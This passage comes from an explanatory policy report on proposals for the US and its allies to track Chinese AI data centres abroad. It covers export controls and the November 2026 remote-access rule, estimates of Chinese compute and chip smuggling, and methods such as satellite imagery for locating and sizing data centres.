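# Allied cooperation to monitor and counter China's AI infrastructure abroad

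## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Some American policy organisations want the United States and its allies to track China's artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure abroad and respond to it together. This would go beyond existing US restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies may buy. Companies and governments train and run AI in data centres, which hold thousands of these specialised chips. China is building data centres quickly at home, and Chinese companies also own, equip or rent some in other countries.

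One proposal appears in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, a report released on 29 May 2025 by two American organisations, Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Strider is a private intelligence company, and SCSP is a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. In two sentences near its end, the report recommends that the United States launch an effort with "Five Eyes and like-minded allies" to track Chinese AI projects abroad. The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with one another. The tracking would concentrate on countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

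The effort would have three parts: shared intelligence, technical help for partner countries that want to build secure data centres, and "coordinated restrictions on risky AI research partnerships". Strider and SCSP do not say which allies count as like-minded, who would run the effort, or what the partners should do about a data centre once they find it.

The part about research comes from another of their findings, which has little to do with buildings abroad. Strider identified 318 Chinese organisations that own, operate or supply AI data centres, and found that 28 of them had worked on AI research since 2017 with an organisation in a Five Eyes country or Japan. Of those 28, 18 had also worked with research institutes that Strider links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. China Telecom, for instance, published work on machine learning with a PLA university in 2025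 and has collaborated with American, British and Australian organisations. However, Strider and SCSP use the PLA label broadly, applying it even to Tsinghua and Zhejiang, two large general universities.

Strider sells monitoring of this kind. Strider (2022) described itself as a provider of proprietary data and software to Fortune 500 companies, government agencies and research institutions. It later raised another $55 million and planned to expand in Europe and Asia and focus more on public-sector buyers, as Coverager reported in *Strider Technologies raises $55 million*. Strider (2026) announced in April that it had hired a former chief data and AI officer of the British Ministry of Defence. An allied tracking effort would bring together many of the governments that the company wants as customers. This commercial interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it matters more because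 outsiders cannot easily check the work. Strider drew partly on its own proprietary data, and readers have to write to the company to see the sources.

### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or one of Huawei's Ascend series, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the calculating capacity available for AI, which depends on the number and speed of the chips. American regulators measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip handles. An H100 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

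An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country or change hands abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate, as the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explains in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

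BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. In January 2025 it added Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, out of concern that the company could support China's military modernisation. Strider and SCSP, which use Zhipu as one of their cases, note that it is a registered supplier to the PLA but concede that there is no direct evidence of military use of its models.

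The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that factories abroad make with American technology. Nvidia, for example, designs the H100 chip in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and SK Hynix of South Korea supplies its fast memory. A server maker mounts eight of the chips in one machine and sells it to a data-centre operator in, say, Malaysia. The chips may never have entered the United States, so an ordinary export law would not cover them.

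Since 19 November 2026 the Malaysian sale has needed a licence, unless the buyer's parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places that BIS added because of the risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a legally exported item to a user or country that was not allowed to have it, as when an operator quietly resells a server to a firm in Shenzhen. American officials try to catch it with end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that the equipment is where the buyer said it would be.

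No single government controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. The Syrian state news agency SANA (2026), summarising a report to the US Congress, said the United States and its allies lead in chip design and software, Taiwan in the most advanced manufacturing, the Netherlands in the finest lithography, and South Korea and the United States in high-bandwidth memory. If Washington bans a sale and a company elsewhere makes the sale instead, which export-control officials call backfill, the ban costs American firms money and achieves little.

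### The White House plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In it, the administration directs the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials on "global chip export control enforcement". They are to identify countries or regions "where chips are being diverted" and increase end-use checks in the riskiest ones, especially where BIS has no export control officer stationed.

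The White House writes, "We should encourage partners and allies to follow U.S. controls, and not backfill." Against those who do backfill, it wants to use "tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs". A secondary tariff is an import duty that punishes a country for its dealings with a third one. The administration also wants more "plurilateral controls", agreed among a chosen group of states, so that it need not rely only on treaty bodies with a wide membership. It promises to "induce key allies" to adopt matching controls but does not say what the inducements could be, as the trade publication Export Compliance Daily pointed out in *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement*.

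The plan has rough counterparts to much of what Strider and SCSP ask for. The White House wants to share information with allies on how to protect technology, including in basic research and higher education. Strider and SCSP would give partner countries technical help with secure data centres, whereas the White House would sell them complete packages of American hardware, models and software that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Pillar I, the part of the plan on domestic innovation, also directs agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects", but it names only American agencies to do this.

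Washington later put more pressure on its partners. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), an August Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a draft US message to dozens of countries. In the draft, Washington warns them that joining China's competing AI framework would shut them out of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition.

Strider and SCSP want to track Chinese projects, while the White House's monitoring covers American chips. A data centre in Southeast Asia could therefore fall under one effort but not the other. What governments can do about it depends on who owns it, whose chips it holds and who uses them.

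### Three cases that call for different responses

Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, of which only two, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines, are outside China. American law already bars the Chinese owner of a centre abroad from buying advanced American chips without a licence, but it does not stop the owner from building the centre and filling it with Chinese chips. The host country decides whether to allow that, because its government controls the land, the power connection and the permits. Allies can warn the host government, advise it or make it a better offer.

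A data centre can also have a non-Chinese owner, perhaps a local telephone company, and run on Chinese chips. Ownership records would not reveal this, so anyone tracking it has to find out what equipment is inside. American officials have less leverage here than in any other case. Neither the Chinese seller nor the foreign buyer needs Washington's permission unless the foreign direct product rule covers the chips because their makers used American tools. Even then, enforcing the rule would mean punishing a company in a country that the United States hopes to win over. Offering a competing supplier would probably be more effective than enforcement.

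The remaining case is a foreign centre that holds legally exported American chips and rents them to a Chinese company, which lawyers call remote access. The chips stay where they are, and BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026, BIS (2026) released a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, exporters need a licence for chips that they know are going to a centre that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips.

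Here the United States has leverage, because the operator wants to keep buying American hardware. But evidence is hard to get, because satellite images cannot show who has logged in and the useful records are the operator's own customer files.

### The harms that proponents fear

Proponents mainly fear military use, Chinese access to other countries' data, evasion of chip controls, and lasting dependence on Chinese suppliers. The evidence is stronger for some of these fears than for others.

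Strider and SCSP argue that centres in Belt and Road countries could give PLA forces operating abroad extra compute. They found that 88 of 856 organisations behind China's AI data centres had at least one tie to the military, the defence industry or an organisation under American restrictions. However, a tie can be as slight as being on a list of registered suppliers, and nearly all the centres in question are inside China. Better evidence of military demand comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China. According to UA.News's *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission's November 2026 report describes the PLA as actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. SANA adds that this finding came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American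 research centre that had studied Chinese military procurement documents. This is evidence that the PLA wants the chips, but not that it uses data centres abroad to get access to them.

An older worry is about data. Whoever runs a server may be able to read what is on it, alter it or switch it off. The Baker Institute (2025), a policy institute at Rice University in Texas, warns that control of hardware "opens the door to purposeful, covert manipulation of information flows". Its example is Amazon's cloud business, which in 2021 shut down the accounts of NSO, an Israeli spyware company, after an investigation by Amnesty International. Most people would approve of that decision, but a government choosing between a Chinese and an American supplier could fairly conclude that either would hold the same power over it.

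The claim that China evades chip controls has the firmest support. The commission reported that Chinese companies had gained remote access to Nvidia chips through data centres in third countries, including Malaysia. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in a November 2026 report that China combines legal purchases with smuggling networks and fraud, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). Strider and SCSP had raised the possibility of evasion through overseas data centres in 2025, when renting chips there was still largely lawful.

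The White House's main concern about allies is lasting dependence, and it wants American exports to stop rivals "from making our allies dependent on foreign adversary technology". The worrying precedent in this debate is 5G, the mobile-network standard for which the Chinese company Huawei supplied much of the world's equipment. The Baker Institute counts the failure to compete with China in 5G among the largest American technology policy mistakes of the past 25 years.

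### The case that this is ordinary commerce

Chinese officials and state media reject the premise. Asked about Pax Silica in November 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times makes an economic argument in *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase*. It cites estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre takes about 12 months to build in China, compared with more than three years for projects in the United States, and costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt, compared with $8 million to $12 million. The editorial concerns centres inside China and the newspaper is clearly partisan, but a host government that wants compute soon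 and cheaply could consider a Chinese builder without any geopolitical motive.

Another reason for less alarm is that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank.

Strider and SCSP argue that the Chinese state is directing the expansion, which they call "not a market trend." Their best evidence is a 2023 plan in which Chinese ministries called for "overseas computing facilities" in Belt and Road countries. This shows that the state encourages the expansion. But the American plan also enlists the Export-Import Bank and other public agencies to help sell AI systems abroad, so state encouragement alone doesn't show that a project is strategic rather than commercial.

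The two sides disagree about whether to judge a data centre by what it does now. The sceptics do, and they find that most centres are doing ordinary business. The proponents worry about what Beijing could order a Chinese company to do later, and a record of good behaviour cannot rule that out. American regulators have in practice accepted part of the sceptics' view. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign centre may still rent American chips to a Chinese company without a licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, as long as BIS receives a report.

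## What is China building, and how much of it is abroad?

China is building most of its AI data centres at home, and the central government tries to steer where they go. Under the "East Data, West Compute" policy, which was developed in 2020 and 2021, planners named computing hubs in the crowded east, such as the Yangtze River Delta, and in western regions with plentiful clean energy, such as Gansu and Inner Mongolia. They want the largest centres in the west. A 2023 directive required the hubs to take 60% of all new computing capacity.

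As part of the same programme, China's industry ministry (MIIT), its internet regulator and other agencies published the "Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure" in 2023. The plan calls for computing facilities in Belt and Road countries. It set a 2025 target of 300 exaflops of computing power, with 35% of it, or 105 exaflops, for AI. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Strider and SCSP cite no target or budget for the overseas facilities, so the plan can't be used to estimate how many centres Beijing wants abroad.

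### How Strider counted 207 centres

Of the 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres that Strider identified, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. In 2024, 44 of the operating centres opened and 64 of the others were announced. Every administrative region of China except Tibet had at least one. Only two were abroad: the Digital Hyperspace Indonesia Project in Jakarta, which opened in May 2024, and the HIVE Hybrid Data Center in Pasig, Philippines, which was announced in early 2025.

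To get onto the list, a centre had to pass four tests:

- Chinese-language sources call it an "intelligence computing center" or a "supercomputing center".
- Authoritative Chinese sources describe it as used for deep learning, machine learning or similar services.
- A Chinese organisation owns it.
- Its announcement came before March 2025.

These tests work reasonably well inside China, where officials and companies use the labels. They probably still miss some centres there, since a consultancy affiliated with MIIT counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024.

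These criteria would miss most of what matters abroad. A Chinese cloud company in Malaysia may sell its services in English and call its building a data centre or a cloud region, so the Chinese label never appears. A company that rents space or chips in someone else's building fails the ownership test, however much computing it does there. The count also omits everything announced since March 2025, including much of the Southeast Asian building boom. The count of two centres abroad is therefore a minimum for one narrow type of centre.

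### Why the 750-exaflop total is soft

Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaflops across the centres for which they had capacity figures, about seven times the official target for AI, and conclude that China will exceed the target. They give the number of centres included in the total as 184 in one place and 170 in another, and their breakdown by status adds up to 168.

A bigger problem is that the total combines planned and operating capacity. About 395 exaflops belong to centres that had only been announced, and about 350 to operating ones. Strider counted phased projects at their maximum planned capacity, so even the 350 includes capacity in unbuilt halls. Strider and SCSP acknowledge that many of the centres will take five to ten years to fill.

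The total also combines figures measured at different levels of precision. An AI chip can do roughly twice as many calculations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit numbers, so the same machine can have two ratings. The official target uses 32-bit numbers, as *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) also reports. The 105 exaflops are equivalent to about 210 at 16-bit precision. Strider could not establish which precision most centres had used in their announcements and added the figures without converting them.

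As a rough correction, we can count only the operating centres and assume that all their figures are 16-bit. Their 350 exaflops would then be 175 in the target's units, still above the target of 105. Strider and SCSP's conclusion would still hold, but the margin would fall from sevenfold to less than twofold.

Strider and SCSP also cite a 2024 estimate of 725.3 exaflops by the market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. It agrees with their own total only by coincidence, because IDC and Inspur estimated the 16-bit performance of China's AI chips, whereas Strider added up the announced capacity of fewer than 200 centres, much of it unbuilt.

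Newer official figures far exceed the 2025 target. China had 788 exaflops of 16-bit AI compute by June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). A year later MIIT reported 2,185, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, 2026). By the end of September 2026 the figure was 2,592, and 52 centres each held more than 10,000 AI chips, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа (*Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, 2026). IDC had expected China to reach about that level only in 2028.

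### China's compute against America's

Researchers usually convert such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical performance. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so 2,592 exaflops would equal roughly 2.6 million H100s.

Independent estimates are of the same order of magnitude, though they also count smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A later study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, as ServerNews reported in October 2026.

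How far China trails the United States depends heavily on what one measures. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and puts China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States. These totals cover data centres of every kind, including those that run ordinary websites. The study also notes that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

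The gap is wider when measured in AI chips. The research group Epoch AI used customs records and production data to trace where chips went. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. IFP puts the American lead in compute for training models higher, at about sixteen to one.

Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk, which includes both, puts the share at about an eighth. The two studies use different methods, so the difference is not an exact measure of how much compute China gets through smuggling and renting, but it suggests that these routes matter a great deal.

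Even China's flagship AI data centres are small by American standards. Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The main reason is a shortage of good chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Each is weaker than Nvidia's chips, so the 2026 output would equal only 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. David Feith, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, cites a lower IFP estimate of 1% to 2% of American production.

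Huawei also depends on foreign parts for the chips it makes. Its best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

This fits poorly with the official statistics. Growth of 146% in the year to September 2026 implies that China added some 1,500 exaflops, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output for all of 2026 would cover little more than half of that. The rest must have come from other Chinese makers, imports and smuggling, unless the official count is too high. Outsiders cannot tell which from the Chinese statistics they can see.

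### Chinese-owned and Chinese-equipped centres abroad

Chinese cloud companies own or run far more centres abroad than the two on Strider's list. Alibaba has six in Malaysia, three in the southern state of Johor and three around Kuala Lumpur, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). The newest opened on 19 November 2026, the day the new American licensing rule took effect. iG also lists South Korea, Thailand, the Philippines and Mexico among the countries where Alibaba has invested. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

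Taiwan's Economic Daily reported that Alibaba Cloud had 29 regions, according to Zuhair in *China’s “Big Tech” CSPs Are Accelerating Their Overseas Expansion*. A region is a group of data centres that serves one area, and the total appears to include regions in China. The newspaper also reported that Huawei and Tencent were spending on expansion abroad, and that Chinese providers already had a strong presence in Malaysia, Thailand and the Gulf states.

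Adding up cloud regions would exaggerate how much of the infrastructure is for AI, however, just as Strider's labels understate it. A region may hold thousands of AI chips or hardly any, because companies also rent cloud servers for storage, payments and online shops. Spending plans are no better a guide. Alibaba's promise of at least $52 billion over three years, which McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* cites, covers cloud and AI infrastructure worldwide. The big Chinese providers were still serving mostly domestic customers in late 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025).

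There is less evidence of centres abroad that run on Chinese chips. The Economic Daily reported that Ascend chips were in use in Malaysia but did not say how many. Huawei's exports are probably small for now, because its production is limited. Chinese developers already want more AI chips than they can get, and selling Ascends abroad leaves fewer for them. Beijing could still spare a few thousand chips to place abroad for political reasons, which would be plenty for a small country's first national AI centre and a tiny share of China's total.

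The Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, is hard to map because its projects are labelled inconsistently. Chinese planners first set out the idea in 2015, and Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates joined China in a declaration on it in 2017. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) describes a loose framework in which companies start most of the projects. Some firms or local governments attach the label to a commercial deal after the fact. A list of Digital Silk Road projects would therefore include ordinary business deals and leave out data centres that nobody had labelled.

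Thibaut finds that China's effort abroad concentrates on Asia, especially Southeast Asia, followed by Africa and, well behind, Latin America. In Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, companies have built "smart city" systems for traffic and surveillance on Chinese-supplied networks. They increasingly sell the network, data centre and applications as one bundle, so a Chinese-equipped data centre may be listed in a telecoms or city-management contract rather than as an AI project.

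### American chips rented by Chinese companies

Rented compute is the largest part of China's AI capacity abroad. IFP estimated that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews. That is more than Huawei will make this year and a little under a quarter of China's total compute. IFP expected the figure to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the total. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, depending on the press account of the study.

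Most data centres in Southeast Asia are shared buildings where tenants install their own servers. The investment firm Natixis found that companies had built only 16% of the region's data centres for their own use, against 48% in the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Owners of the shared buildings include American private equity firms, regional conglomerates and Chinese-linked companies.

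Natixis estimates that 32% of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese owner or tenant. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and around 15% in Singapore. Landlords disclose little about their tenants, and if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share for the four countries would be 63%.

Chinese demand also explains much of the size of the region's new data centres. Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a building site the size of 117 football pitches an hour from Kuala Lumpur, where a Chinese company planned to use Nvidia's advanced chips. American companies are also building in the region. iG reports investments of $6 billion each by Amazon and Oracle along the Strait of Malacca.

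Chinese companies also rent computing power outside Southeast Asia. Natixis says the new American rule could affect deals in Japan and ByteDance's data centres in Finland. iG reports that Tencent signed a five-year, $7 billion contract with Oracle in October 2026 for the equivalent of 100,000 modern training chips, but the deal collapsed within weeks. Neither company explained why. Press reports blamed pressure from Washington, which had security concerns, and from Beijing, which wanted demand to go to Chinese chipmakers.

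These estimates are much less certain than their decimal places imply. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) tries to bound the amount by subtracting the chips that nobody could have rented to a Chinese customer from all the American AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025. The result is between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. IFP's estimate falls within that range, but so would an estimate several times larger.

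The forecasts for 2027 also predate the November rule. Nvidia has since told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a computing-market entrepreneur says that Asia-Pacific operators that had counted on Chinese tenants now have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to American customers. Chinese companies may already be renting less computing capacity abroad.

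### The evidence for military use

Strider and SCSP's main evidence is that 88 of the 856 organisations in their sample had military, defence or sanctions ties. Fifty-nine had a tie to the PLA, 53 to the defence industry and 29 to an organisation under American restrictions, and many had more than one of these ties. The sample is broad, and more than 500 organisations are in it only because they are the direct parent of a company that owns, runs or supplies a centre.

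The ties are also broad. They cover registered PLA suppliers, organisations that do business with a state arms conglomerate, and customers of a company on an American restricted list. Such a tie shows that the organisation deals with the military or its suppliers, or has signed up to do so, but not that soldiers use the data centre.

Strider also screened more than 2,000 companies that had registered AI algorithms with the Chinese internet regulator, and 208 of them had the same kinds of ties. That is about one in ten, roughly the same share as in the data centre group. Military ties of this sort seem to be common among Chinese technology companies, and a tracking effort that treated every one as a warning would spend most of its time on ordinary suppliers.

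Some of the case studies are stronger. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which Huawei helped to set up, advertises "smart military" services that include drone development and military databases. This marketing may overstate what the PLA has bought, but it concerns the centre itself rather than a parent company's customers. However, Chengdu is in south-west China, and Strider and SCSP offer no comparable example abroad.

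The closest example they give is Beijing Sinnet, a registered PLA supplier that is a partner in an underwater AI centre off Hainan and has subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. They do not report that either subsidiary runs an AI data centre. A joint tracking effort could sensibly start by checking whether either does.

### The evidence on data and dependence

Fears that other countries could become dependent on China, or that China could access their governments' data, apply mainly to data centres that Chinese companies own or equip. Alibaba gains no control over Malaysia's records by renting chips from a Malaysian data centre, so these fears have little relevance to rented capacity, which makes up the largest part of China's AI infrastructure abroad.

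Strider and SCSP note that earlier analysts had concentrated on the risk that Beijing could gain access to other countries' sensitive information, but cite no case in which it did so through an AI data centre. A government can reasonably act before an incident occurs, but it should recognise that it is acting on a risk.

The telecoms precedent for dependence includes older networks as well as 5G. Thibaut reports that by 2021 Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70% of its 4G networks. She argues that a country that has bought one layer of a Chinese system has reason to buy the next, because the parts work together and replacing them is expensive. For AI centres, such dependence is still mostly a forecast, but it would become a more pressing concern if Huawei overcame its memory shortage and had chips to spare.

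### The evidence on access to American chips

There is much better evidence that overseas centres give Chinese developers access to chips they cannot buy. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. It suggests that they prefer third countries to the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. Digital Watch's *AI development by Chinese companies shifts abroad*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that both companies train models this way in server space leased from non-Chinese operators. Chinese practitioners gave a similar account at an AI conference, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

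The predicted effects of the November rule also suggest that some Chinese developers depend on overseas chips. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that a source told Reuters the restrictions could push Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot, another Beijing developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute. Both predictions come from anonymous sources. American companies have also been stopping Chinese developers from training on the output of their models, which could cause delays too. DeepSeek is an exception to the dependence on overseas chips because it stockpiled Nvidia chips early and trains in China.

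Until November most of this renting was lawful, so it is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of cheating. Chips are also smuggled into China, but investigators have documented only a tiny fraction of the smuggling they infer. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence comes from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

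C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found Chinese procurement contracts in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. The $3 billion gap in the trade data is more than 200 times the value of the traced shipments. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as goods that pass through a third port or that the two customs services classify differently.

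## How can outsiders find and measure a data centre?

Customs records can show that servers disappeared between Malaysia and China, but not where they are running now. To track a data centre, governments need to know where it is, how much electricity its computers can draw, which chips it holds and who uses them. Outsiders can often work out the location and power supply from public sources. Identifying the chips is harder, and identifying the users usually requires the operator's help.

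### Satellite images

Epoch AI runs the best-documented public effort, which covered 96 AI data centres by early December 2026, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI publishes its method in some detail. Its analysts learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then search images of the area until they find it. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

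- cooling equipment with large fans, beside the building or on its roof
- backup diesel generators in a row along the building
- an electrical substation nearby, which in China often has a building of its own

The analysts then count the cooling units. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system shows roughly how much power they can use. A statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. The analysts multiply that capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for the heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit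 document.

Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch AI's checks suggest that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts usually means between 70 and 140. Misidentified equipment causes bigger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater centre in Wisconsin, the model first gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some buildings have no visible cooling at all. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

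Satellite images also show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI dated the opening of the first building at Huawei's Horinger centre to June 2025, partly from the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in an image. A later image showed water vapour above some of the towers, which suggested they were still running.

Satellite images are a good check on what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the centre by September 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial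 phase. Nearly half the centres that Strider counted existed only as announcements, and satellite images would show how many of those sites had at least been cleared for building. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellites poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and Epoch AI's analysts nearly always start from a written clue.

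### How much of China the images cover

Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its coverage of China is much thinner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026, and only three were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres of all kinds.

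Globaia points to the limits of open sources. Satellites can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, but analysts also need permits, planning documents and local news to know where to look and what a company intends to build, and governments vary widely in what they publish. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned sites.

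### Small and hidden sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before each detection method fails. It concludes that satellites work well above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt centre has chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

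Koopmanschap and Barten draw partly on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, though four is a tiny sample. They acknowledge that their detection limit rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Even so, the limit matters for the American rule of November 2026, because its licensing threshold is about 760 H100s, which would draw less than 1 megawatt. A centre could pass the threshold in a building that no satellite analyst would notice, or in about 1% of the space on a 100-megawatt campus.

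These findings also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out hidden centres with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. In Southeast Asia, landlords advertise their buildings, so companies have less reason to hide them, but a Chinese tenant has more reason to keep its name off the lease.

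### What 100 megawatts can hold

Even if analysts know that a site's computers can draw exactly 100 megawatts, they don't know its compute, because that also depends on which chips are inside.

The first case is a data centre filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, each of which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts each system's performance at 300 petaflops (0.3 exaflops) on 16-bit numbers. That is about 0.78 petaflops per chip, nearly four-fifths of an H100's performance.

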